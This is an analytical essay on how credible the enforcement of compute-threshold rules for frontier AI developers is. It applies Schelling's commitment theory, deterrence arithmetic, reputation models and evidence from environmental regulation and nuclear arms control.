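# Credibility and enforcement of rules on frontier AI compute

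## Rules on AI compute and what makes a threat credible

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2023, governments have written rules that apply once a model's training exceeds a set amount of compute, and some proposals go further and call for an international treaty to cap training. Each rule is backed by a threatened response, which is what the enforcer says it will do to a violator. The response may be a fine, exclusion from a market, sanctions or, in the most drastic proposals, the sabotage or destruction of a data centre.

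A rule on AI compute deters only if the party bound by it expects a violation to bring the threatened response. The rule's credibility is how likely that party thinks the response is once a violation has been detected. Credibility can be low even when the enforcer is powerful and the violation is obvious. The theory of why this happens comes from work on wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s, and it applies to AI compute with few changes.

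### Why governments regulate through compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) attribute most of compute's appeal as a point of control to this difference. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) typically needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre whose size and power use make it hard to hide. Suppliers and states can deny buyers chips, and outsiders can count chips and measure what they do. Only a few firms dominate several key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits.

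These properties hold for industrial-scale compute and weaken at smaller scales. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware put a given capability within reach of smaller buyers, that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give people a reason to divert chips or find ways around the rules.

A compute threshold turns the idea into law. It is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, counted in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out during training. FLOP are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare the amount of compute to the distance that a car has travelled; the speed of the chips is then the speed of the car. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations per second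 reaches 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. (The mix-up is common. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, give the European and American thresholds in operations per second, which would make them limits on machines. They are limits on training runs.)

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force, at 10^26 operations, and required developers above it to report to the federal government. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, using a figure that developers can estimate before training and authorities can verify afterwards. They warn against reading the number as a measure of danger. A threshold helps a regulator decide which developers to look at, but does not determine what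 the regulator will do on finding a violation.

### From a rule to a response

Enforcement takes four steps: setting a rule, detecting a violation, deciding to respond, and carrying out the response. If any step fails, the violator goes unpunished, and each kind of failure needs a different fix.

Writing on compute has focused mostly on detection. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed that the American order and the AI Act, then still a proposal, lacked robust ways to verify compliance and respond to violations, and that authorities often relied on what companies chose to report about themselves. They proposed enlisting compute providers, the firms that rent out data-centre capacity. A provider already holds billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, which it could probably use to work out whether a job is a large training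 run and how much compute it has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to establish which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation.

Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could cut off a customer who lacks a licence, much as an airline must refuse boarding to some passengers. However, leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest providers. The proposal closes the legal gap this creates, since a developer could not escape the rules by calling its usage internal, but it does less to address the conflict of interest. A provider that must cut off its largest customer, or itself, has a strong incentive to find that no violation took place.

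The legal discussion has the same imbalance, with more attention to verification than to enforcement. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify the use of chips, how the verifiers would keep the information secure, and whether companies would accept monitoring firmware on their hardware. They sketch an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check declared training runs against the compute used. They give little more than a sentence to what governments would do about a confirmed violation, although a government with proof would still have to decide whether to act on it.

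### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which he later included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would want to do anyway, as when a country says it will fight if invaded. Others announce an act that the threatener would not want to carry out when the time came, because it would hurt both sides. His examples of the second kind are massive nuclear retaliation for a small encroachment and a costly strike over a few cents of wages.

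A two-move game shows the credibility problem. A developer first chooses whether to comply with a compute limit. If it violates the limit and the enforcer finds out, the enforcer chooses whether to punish it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Developer | Enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, enforcer lets it pass | +1 | −5 |
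| Developer violates, enforcer punishes | −9 | −7 |

The violation lowers the enforcer's payoff by 5. Punishing it lowers the payoff by 3 more, through litigation, lost investment or foreign retaliation, and raises it by only 1, because the model now exists and its owner may have copied it. We can solve the game by starting with the last move. Once the violation has happened, the enforcer gets −5 if it lets the violation pass and −7 if it punishes, so it lets it pass. The developer foresees this and violates, because violating gives it +1 and complying gives it 0. The enforcer ends up with −5, whereas it would have had 0, without punishing anyone, if the developer had believed the threat.

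This is the commitment problem, in which the enforcer gains from threatening a response beforehand but would rather not carry it out afterwards. The problem depends on the order of moves. If both sides instead chose complete plans at the same moment, "comply" and "punish any violation" would be a stable pair, since the developer does not want to risk −9 and the enforcer loses nothing by making a threat that nobody tests. Game theorists of the 1950s often reduced games to simultaneous plans of this kind, which tends to hide questions of timing and information, as *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains. Myerson credits Schelling's examples with showing later theorists that they needed something better, and they went on to develop solution concepts for games that unfold in stages. Under these concepts, the plan "punish any violation" fails because the enforcer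 would abandon it when its turn came to act.

Schelling also saw that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in finding that it did not quite apply, because the violator wants to escape punishment and the enforcer wants to escape the burden of imposing it. His example in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), is the Berlin Wall. Western governments had committed themselves firmly to West Berlin, where their soldiers were stationed, but only loosely to the city as a whole. When the Wall went up, they interpreted their obligation leniently. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably counted on this.

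The problem does not affect all punishments equally. If the enforcer's payoff from punishing were −4 in the table, which is better than its payoff from letting the violation pass, the threat would be credible without further support. A modest fine that brings in revenue and provokes nobody may meet this condition. A strike on a foreign data centre is near the opposite extreme, and threats like it need support to be credible.

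### Schelling's remedies

A commitment device makes it impossible or damaging for the enforcer to withhold the response. In the table, it either removes the middle row or makes that row worse for the enforcer than the bottom one. Schelling described several such devices.

A threat is more credible when whoever makes it has no discretion to withhold the punishment. Schelling advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion in carrying out the threat", and tying the threat to acts that everybody can see, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. For example, it may be necessary to punish people for carrying weapons when the real concern is their use. A compute threshold fits this advice rather well, because an operation count is easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous. The penalty needs to be as definite as the offence. In 1950 the American agency that ran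 the Marshall Plan announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. The announcement lacked plausibility because the agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had cut a country's aid.

Engineers might go further and remove the human decision from enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the networking between chips, which would enforce a cap on compute directly. If these limits worked, nobody could carry out an oversized run, so no enforcer would have to be willing to punish one. Remote enforcement through the hardware, which they also discuss, helps less as long as an official must decide to use it.

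Delegating a threat to someone with different incentives can make it more credible. When a collision is being settled out of court, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist can, because the company has future accidents to consider. The ideal agent in Schelling's essay has a salary or business reputation that depends on carrying out the threat, and does not suffer the other consequences. By that standard, a regulator responsible only for enforcement is a better agent than a ministry that must also attract data centres, and a compute provider that depends on its customers' fees is a poor one. Instructions given in advance can have a similar effect. A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling cites, told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

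An enforcer can stake its reputation on a threat by declaring it so publicly that backing down would discredit its other threats. Punishing a violation then helps the enforcer in later cases, which Schelling calls "the long-run value of a fulfilled threat". This works only if there are later cases and if others can see both the threat and the outcome, so a confidential settlement defeats it. An enforcer also cannot stake its reputation on every threat. Schelling warned that pledging the nation's honour over every small territory would "cheapen the currency". Political scientists disagree about how much one lapse harms later threats.

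Splitting a threat into smaller ones can make it more credible. Ending a foreign aid programme would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe the threat, but a small cut for each small misuse is believable, and the first few cuts serve as lessons. Schelling adds that the threatener can also penalise preparatory steps that are harmless in themselves. For compute, this could mean separate, modest penalties for failing to register a cluster, refusing an inspection, or starting a run without notice, all well before anyone reaches a forbidden total of compute.

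Two of these remedies conflict. A sharp limit removes discretion, but it also lets a violator know exactly how far it can go. Schelling thought it unwise to define a transgression by "some critical degree or amount", since an opponent who moves in small steps may never commit the dramatic act that would trigger a large response. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand by small moves, quotes his description of an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and increases it imperceptibly. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 breaks no rule, while one that finishes at 1.01 × 10^26 exceeds the limit by so little that a heavy penalty looks absurd. The next developer can then go slightly further. Penalties that rise with the size of the excess would address this problem, but only if they can be made small enough for minor violations,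 which is possible with fines but not with the destruction of a data centre.

The most direct challenge to all this is empirical. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states do not tie their hands. Leaders and societies fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they make commitments that leave them a way out, and he finds this even in the Cold War crises that Schelling used as illustrations. On this argument, a government with tied hands might well be more credible, but governments will not accept the risk. How far this applies to AI rules depends on the response to a violation. An unwanted war, above all a nuclear one, would do immense harm, and a fine carries no comparable risk, so a legislature could accept automatic fines and still refuse automatic strikes. Reiter's finding implies that governments will be least willing to adopt a commitment device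 for the severest threats, which need one most.

### How much detection and how much punishment

The two-move game assumed that the enforcer always finds the violation. In practice it finds some. Let p be the chance that it detects a violation and r the chance that it punishes a violation it has detected. Let g be the developer's gain from violating, and b its net loss if punished, after counting whatever it gained. Set the value of complying at zero. A violator is punished with probability p × r and otherwise keeps the gain, so violating is worth

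g × (1 − p × r) − b × p × r

on average. Complying is at least as good when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

p × r × (g + b) ≥ g.

Deterrence here means making the expected loss from an act exceed the expected gain. If the two are equal, the developer is indifferent. This expected-value calculation assumes that the developer weighs gains and losses equally.

Take g = 1 and b = 9, the developer's payoffs in the table above. Then p × r must reach 1/10.

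| Share of detected violations punished (r) | Detection needed (p) |
| --- | --- |
| All | 10% |
| One in two | 20% |
| One in three | 30% |
| One in ten | 100% |
| Fewer than one in ten | No amount suffices |

The bottom row shows the commitment problem. If the developer has reasoned backwards through the game and concluded that r is close to zero, more inspectors, better chip registries and closer monitoring of workloads will not change its behaviour, because they only raise p, which is multiplied by almost zero. An enforcer that punishes every violation it finds, however, can deter even with rather patchy surveillance.

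A bigger penalty may not make up for a low r, because raising the penalty usually lowers r further. Schelling held that a threat is too large only when its size interferes with its credibility. It often does, because bigger punishments usually hurt the punisher more too. Suppose b rises from 9 to 99, which lowers the p × r needed for deterrence from 1/10 to 1/100. If the enforcer would have imposed the smaller penalty in half of detected cases but will impose the larger one in only one in fifty, the detection rate needed rises from 20% to 50%, and the tougher rule deters less.

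The gain from a violation can also change. If a fixed penalty takes 10 from a violator who gains 1, the net loss is 9. If the gain triples because a rival is close behind, the net loss falls to 7, and the chance that a violation is both detected and punished (p × r) must reach 30% to deter it. If the enforcer punishes one in three detected violations, it has to detect 90% of all violations.

False alarms weaken deterrence. If a compliant developer faces some chance q of suffering the same penalty, the expected value of complying falls below zero, and the condition becomes (p × r − q) × (g + b) ≥ g. The threat deters only to the extent that violators are more likely to be penalized than compliant developers. At q = 5%, the original example needs p × r to reach 15%. This is a reason to leave enforcers some discretion where the evidence is doubtful, which is in tension with the advice to remove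 discretion.

Both p and r represent what the developer believes. If an enforcer fully intends to punish but has convinced nobody of this, r is low.

### Why a response may never be seen

A compute rule may go for years without a single penalty. There are four possible reasons, and from outside they can look identical.

Everyone may have complied. A threat that works is never carried out, so an empty record of punishments is what perfect deterrence would produce.

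Violations may have gone undetected. In that case the probability of detection, p, is too low, and the remedy is better inspection. An inspector may also have its own reasons not to look hard, in which case the failure is partly deliberate.

The enforcer may have detected a violation, or received a credible allegation of one, and excused it. In this case, r is the weak term. Excuses are hard to spot because enforcers seldom call them excuses. Schelling noted that a party backing away from a commitment needs a "rationalized reinterpretation" of what it had promised. If an enforcer announces that the conduct fell just outside the rule, it makes an excused violation look like compliance. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the rule said before the case arose.

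Finally, whoever made the rule may have withdrawn it or declined to apply it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its compute threshold, on 20 January 2025.

A rule counts as unenforced only when the enforcer excuses violations or the rule is withdrawn. Compliance means the rule worked, and undetected violations are not evidence of the enforcer's will, because the enforcer never had to decide whether to act. Bills that fail belong in none of these four groups. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as Pistillo and colleagues record, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, before any developer had a duty under it.

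## Whether an unexecuted threat weakens the next one

A developer deciding whether to break a rule on compute needs to estimate r, the chance that the enforcer will punish a violation it has detected. Nobody publishes that figure, but developers can see how the enforcer treated earlier violators. If it let the last one off, they may expect it to let the next one off too. Critics of the American decision not to strike Syria in 2013 thought other governments would reason this way about American threats in general.

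In some economic models, failing to carry out a single threat greatly damages credibility. Political scientists who studied how leaders reasoned during crises found little evidence of this effect, but others who counted disputes over almost two centuries found a good deal of it. The evidence closest to ordinary regulation comes from American paper mills.

### What one case teaches

Suppose developers do not know whether they face a resolute enforcer, which punishes 90% of the violations it detects, or a reluctant one, which punishes 20%. At first they think the two are equally likely, so they expect 55% of detected violations to be punished. Then the enforcer excuses a violation.

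Out of 100 detected violations, a resolute enforcer would excuse 10 and a reluctant one 80. A reluctant enforcer is therefore eight times as likely to excuse a violation, so after one is excused, the chance that this enforcer is resolute drops to 10 in 90, or 11%. Weighting the two punishment rates by the new odds gives an expected r of about 28%. The other rows use the same calculation, which applies Bayes's rule for revising beliefs.

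| What developers have seen | Chance that the enforcer is resolute | Expected r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% |
| One violation punished | 82% | 77% |
| One violation excused | 11% | 28% |
| Two violations excused | 2% | 21% |
| One excused, then one punished | 36% | 45% |

With the payoffs used earlier, p × r has to reach 10% to deter a developer. That requires the enforcer to detect 18% of violations at the start, 36% after excusing one, or 13% after punishing one.

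In this example, a punishment does not fully make up for an earlier excusal, but that result depends on the rates chosen. If the resolute enforcer punished 80% of violations and the reluctant one 10%, an excusal would be weaker evidence than a punishment, and one punishment would more than make up for it. A punishment outweighs an excusal whenever the reluctant enforcer punishes less often than the resolute one excuses.

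### The chain-store paradox

The example treats the punishment rates as fixed. But a reluctant enforcer that knows developers are watching might punish early violators to look resolute. It is not obvious that this can work.

The economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem with a chain store that has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. A price war in an early town might deter later rivals, but in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain would share the market and the rival opens. A price war in the second-to-last town could not change that outcome, so the chain would share the market there too, and the rival, knowing this, also opens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens and the chain never fights.

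*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption by having rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. A rival that enters gains b if the chain shares and loses 1 − b if it fights, with b between 0 and 1. With n towns left, the rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a strong chain is greater than b^n. This threshold shrinks quickly as n grows. If b is 1/2 and ten towns remain, the threshold is 1/1024, so a rival that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong chain stays out.

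The two-move compute game set out earlier is the same game in different units. The developer can gain 1 or lose 9, so b is 1/10. If the enforcer detects every violation and developers decide one after another, developers who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the enforcer prefers to punish will be deterred as long as at least four decisions remain, including the current one.

This is because a weak chain has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson trace a case in which b is 1/2 and the initial chance of a strong chain is 1/10. With four or more towns left, every rival stays out. With three left, the threshold for staying out is 1/8, so the rival enters, and a weak chain fights with probability 1/3 under their formula. If the chain fights, the estimated chance that it is strong rises to 1/4. If it shares the market, the estimate falls to zero and stays there, and every remaining rival enters.

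This result is harsher than the table's. A strong chain never gives way, so giving way once proves that the chain is weak. Early price wars leave rivals' initial doubt unchanged, because a weak chain with many towns ahead of it would fight too. The total loss of credibility depends on the assumption that a strong chain always fights. Real enforcers have reasons to drop a case even when they are generally determined to enforce the rules. Once observers allow for that, as in the table, excusing a violation does large but limited damage to credibility.

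The model also assumes that the enforcer cares about the future. A weak chain gives way at the first challenge if it values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one, where a is the value to the chain of a rival staying out, divided by what the chain loses by fighting rather than sharing. In the compute game, a is 2.5, so the cutoff is about 29%. A government that expects to leave office soon, or an agency that expects its rule to be repealed, might well be below it.

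Rivals can have reputations too. When Kreps and Wilson let the chain be unsure about a single rival that can enter repeatedly, the two play a game of chicken, each accepting losses in the hope that the other will give up first. A large developer with many dealings ahead of it would have a similar reason to spend more on contesting its first penalty than the penalty itself was worth.

### Do governments judge threats by the record?

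These models describe what observers would conclude if they reasoned from past behaviour, but there is serious doubt that they do so in international politics. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis, not to the opponent's character, and so do not expect it to retreat again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who test this view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), note that Mercer thinks leaders do attribute resolute behaviour to character. This is nearly the reverse of the chain-store model, in which observers treat backing down as conclusive evidence of weakness but may learn nothing from standing firm.

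Daryl Press reached a more general negative result. He studied how leaders reasoned during crises and found no sign that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines German decision-making in the 1930s, when Britain and France had already let several of Hitler's moves pass. If broken commitments destroy credibility, German leaders should have discounted every later threat. Press finds that they believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. *Calculating Credibility* (Press 2005) adds the crises over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, and reaches the same conclusion.

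Press argues that credibility comes from present power and interests, not that it is unimportant. In a 2014 statement quoted in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”* (Marquez 2014), he says that others will believe a country's threat if it has the power and the interest to carry it out, even if it has bluffed before. On this view, a developer would ignore the fate of earlier violators and consider what the enforcer stands to gain or lose by punishing now.

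Leaders seem to feel bound to act to protect their own credibility, even though they judge opponents by other things, according to a HuffPost commentary on Press's work. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation. Either those leaders made a serious mistake about how others think, or the crisis studies are missing something.

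Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think past behaviour can shape leaders' judgements even when leaders don't mention it, for two reasons. First, power and interests are not really an alternative to reputation. Nobody can observe directly how much a government cares about an issue, so its past behaviour is part of the evidence about its interests. A leader may conclude from an old retreat that an opponent does not care much, and later mention only the conclusion. Second, by the time a crisis begins, everyone has already taken the past record into account, so leaders talk about new information such as troop movements.

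Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its foreign minister looked at British conduct since Suez in 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, and concluded that Britain would not respond with force. He was wrong, but his belief helped bring on the invasion. A researcher who read only what the Argentines said between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct evidence that Britain's past conduct had mattered.

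Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged in the first place. They used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars, and checked for each pair of countries in each year whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. Its bad-reputation score started at 1 the following year and fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero.

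Countries that had yielded the year before were more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as countries that had not yielded in ten years. Part of that gap arose because some countries get into disputes of any kind more often than others, but the ratio was still more than two after controlling for this. The result also held with a different data set on crises, another way of scoring reputation, and a test that removed fixed differences between pairs of countries. Countries without a military victory in the previous ten years were 50% more likely to face a challenge than countries that had won one the year before.

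I would not read "twice as likely" as the causal effect of one retreat. Governments choose when to yield, and a country in difficulty may both yield and attract challengers for reasons that the controls for military and economic strength do not capture. Militarised disputes are also rare between any given pair of countries, so even a doubled chance is small. Many of the power variables that Press emphasises had larger effects. Still, the sceptics predicted no difference, and the difference is large and hard to remove.

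The later exchange narrowed the disagreement. In their 2016 article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo added evidence from other fields, such as the finding that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges afterwards. A sceptic replying in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides still disagree about how much adversaries infer from a state's behaviour in one case about what it will do in the next.

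### Fines at paper mills

Regulation offers better evidence, because the same agency applies the same rule to many firms. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so regulators learned of most violations from the mills themselves. The paper's tests found no evidence of strategic misreporting.

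Detection was high, but the data for 1988 to 1996 contain 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed at every mill in a jurisdiction after any mill there paid a fine, controlling for differences between states and years, inspections, and each mill's own history.

In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across the state. The fined mill responded only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without controls, violation rates were 62% lower in years after a fine than in other years. The estimated effect dropped to about 27% in the second year and was no longer statistically significant.

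By contrast, the regulators' 44 formal orders, notices and similar actions without a fine had no detectable effect on the mill concerned or on other mills. Fines that were 10% larger were associated with only about 1% fewer violations.

Regulators may have issued fines after bad spells, when violations would have fallen anyway. The timing makes this less likely, since unusual spells faded within about three months and fines came on average more than five months after the violation. Fines may also have come when regulators were getting tougher in general and mills noticed this in other ways, which is harder to rule out. The estimates rest on two dozen fines, imposed by only eight of the authorities.

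The study measures what happens after a regulator punishes a violation, not after it excuses one. Shimshack and Ward suppose that mills expect punishment less when a regulator leaves several violations unpunished. The fading of a fine's effect fits that, but they did not estimate it separately. The effect may also have been so large because fines were so rare. A fine from an agency that almost never imposes one shifts beliefs a lot because it is surprising, as a punishment does in the table when observers expect reluctance. A regulator that already fines most violators should not expect one more fine to cut violations by two thirds.

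Firm size also matters, and most frontier developers are large firms or close partners of large firms. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that plants belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

### Naming whom to punish first

An agency that lacks the staff or political support to punish every violator seems bound to lose its reputation, because each unpunished violation lowers r further. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, argued that such an agency should concentrate its enforcement and announce in advance where it will enforce the rules.

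Suppose there are twenty developers with the payoffs used above, so that each complies if its chance of punishment is at least 10%. The agency sees every violation but can punish only one developer a year. If all twenty violate and the agency picks one at random, each faces a 5% chance of punishment, so the yearly punishment deters none of them. If only five violate, each faces a 20% chance and would do better to comply. The tipping point is ten violators. Violations persist if there are more than ten and die out if there are fewer, even though the agency's capacity to punish is the same in both cases.

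Now the agency publishes the order in which it will punish violators. It will punish developer A if A violates. If A complies, it will punish B if B violates, and so on down the list. A would certainly be punished for violating, so A complies. B can predict this and see that the agency's one punishment is now available for B, so B complies too. The same reasoning applies to each developer through the twentieth. If every developer follows this reasoning, the agency never has to punish anyone. The argument still holds when detection is imperfect, as long as the agency catches at least 10% of violations.

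The agency must be clearly able to punish A, the first developer on the list. If A violates the rules and nothing happens, the agency has failed in the one case where it promised to act, and its threat no longer deters the others on the list. A can also reasonably complain of selective treatment unless the order follows a neutral criterion, such as the size of the training run. This may be the hardest part, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each with its own political allies.

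*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) gives a reason for caution about putting the worst offender first. In its model, a regulator has limited resources, and each penalty uses staff time and brings litigation and political trouble. The resources needed to maintain a threat are then proportional to the expected penalty multiplied by how often the firm violates. To maintain an expected penalty of $10,000 per violation, a regulator would have to impose $100,000 a year on a firm that violates ten times a year, but only $1,000 a year on one that violates once a decade.

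When they fitted the model to data on water pollution, frequent violators responded more strongly to a rise in expected penalties, but the cost of carrying out the threats outweighed this. An extra sanction deterred about ten times as many violations when the regulator aimed it at infrequent violators. They do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. Their model also gives each type of firm its own expected penalty and leaves out the effect on onlookers, which was the main finding of their paper-mill study. A regulator that ignored a notorious violator because others were cheaper to deter could lose more through its reputation than it saved. In other settings too, an agency can carry out its threats most cheaply against firms that are already inclined to comply, and it does better to secure their compliance before starting an expensive fight.

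### When an excusal teaches little

The sceptics and their critics could both be right if what observers learn from an excusal depends on how they explain it. In the earlier example of enforcers that punish 90% and 20% of violations, developers might think after an excusal that there was some chance the case was special, meaning that even a resolute enforcer would have let it go. Developers learn nothing about the enforcer from the excusal of a special case, so the expected r is an average of 55%, weighted by the chance that the case was special, and 28%, weighted by the chance that it was not.

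| Chance that the case was special | Expected r in the next ordinary case |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 28% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 52% |

If developers are nearly sure that the case was special, the expected r stays close to the original 55%, as Mercer would predict. If they see nothing special about the case, the expected r falls by half. LeVeck and Narang (2017) describe a similar condition for alliances in *How International Reputation Matters*, where they argue that a broken alliance is a useful signal about a state's reliability only if it separates reliable allies from unreliable ones.

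This account predicts that lessons should be strongest where the parties and the issue stay the same, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have some direct tests. When they dropped the challenger to whom a country had yielded and looked only at onlookers, the increase in the chance of a challenge fell from over 100% to about 60%. Onlookers do learn, but less. The issue mattered much more. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, whereas backing down over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and not a statistically significant one. (Some of the fifteenfold increase may come from neighbours with unsettled claims who simply return for more.)

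Two of the results fit less well. Disputes over a government's policies did not show the same pattern, possibly because that category mixes very different quarrels. A change of leader also made no detectable difference; a country's record of backing down counted as much after the leader responsible had left. This result contradicts the prediction if "same enforcer" means the same people in charge, but it fits better if observers attach the record to the state. In that case, a new head of an AI regulator would inherit the previous head's record of excusing violations.

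The paper mills are close to the ideal case for learning because they are similar plants under one agency and one rule. The study cannot establish how far learning spreads, because Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills respond only to fines in their own jurisdiction.

Enforcing rules on compute seems likely to resemble the case of the mills more than the Cuban missile crisis, at least where a domestic regulator deals with the same few companies year after year. A threat to strike a foreign data centre is much more like the crises Press studied, and I expect a rival facing one to look mainly at the military balance and the stakes.

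An enforcer cannot rescue its reputation just by calling every excused case special, because some circumstances recur. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue against Mercer that even if observers blame the situation, they may expect the same situation next time. If a regulator drops a case because the rule is a month old and its wording is unclear, that excuse will expire as the rule becomes established and better understood. If it drops the case because the developer is too important to the national economy, other developers may still believe that it will enforce the rule against them, but the excused developer has learned that the regulator is very unlikely to enforce the rule against it.

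## Weapons inspections and the response to detected violations

In January 1961, while the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the debate concerned whether instruments and inspectors could catch a secret test. Iklé thought this covered only half of the problem, because a government thinking of cheating also considers what will happen if it is caught. Good inspectors will not stop it if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

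Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that Iklé tried to answer his question, though people who remember the title tend to treat it as rhetorical. A year before posing it, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he had considered four kinds of reaction: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that governments would struggle to keep them up, since the injured country usually has other policies it cares about more than punishing a past violation.

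The distinction between restoring and punishing matters most for deterrence. Suppose one side secretly tests a weapon and the other responds only by resuming its own tests. The violator gains if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it is back where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé summed up the violator's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier formula the violator's net loss b is then zero, so only certain detection followed by a certain response would deter it. A compute cap would have the same weakness if the only sanction for exceeding it were that everyone else could exceed it too.

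Iklé concluded that the injured country must be ready to do more than restore the balance, by spending more on defence and accepting a sharper arms race. Both measures also hurt the country that takes them, so it is hard to commit to them credibly.

The record since then is poor. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examined four cases: German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty, a forbidden Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Deterrence failed in all four, and only the radar case ended in peaceful compliance. The Soviet government had expected the United States to tolerate the radar, but the United States demanded for more than six years that it be dismantled and eventually prevailed, helped by Gorbachev coming to power. Koch, Scheber and Guthe acknowledge that they chose cases in which a state cheated, so their study shows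 what states do after deterrence fails but cannot show how often fear of a response keeps states from cheating.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated several rounds of separation, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which it can use to visit places that a state has not declared. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

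North Korea faced no fixed penalty. The agency could only report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to reconsider. A year later, after North Korea had unloaded the reactor fuel that held physical evidence of its past plutonium production, Washington pressed for sanctions and prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea replied that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and its artillery could reach Seoul.

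Under the Agreed Framework the two governments signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production and was to receive two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil. The special inspection was to wait until much of the work on the reactors was complete. The work never got that far, so the inspection never took place. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to agree. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea had secured a promise of reactors despite refusing an inspection.

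The freeze collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 declared that it had left the treaty with immediate effect, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. The IAEA again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which did nothing. In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device, and within a week the Council imposed sanctions. North Korea has carried out five more tests since.

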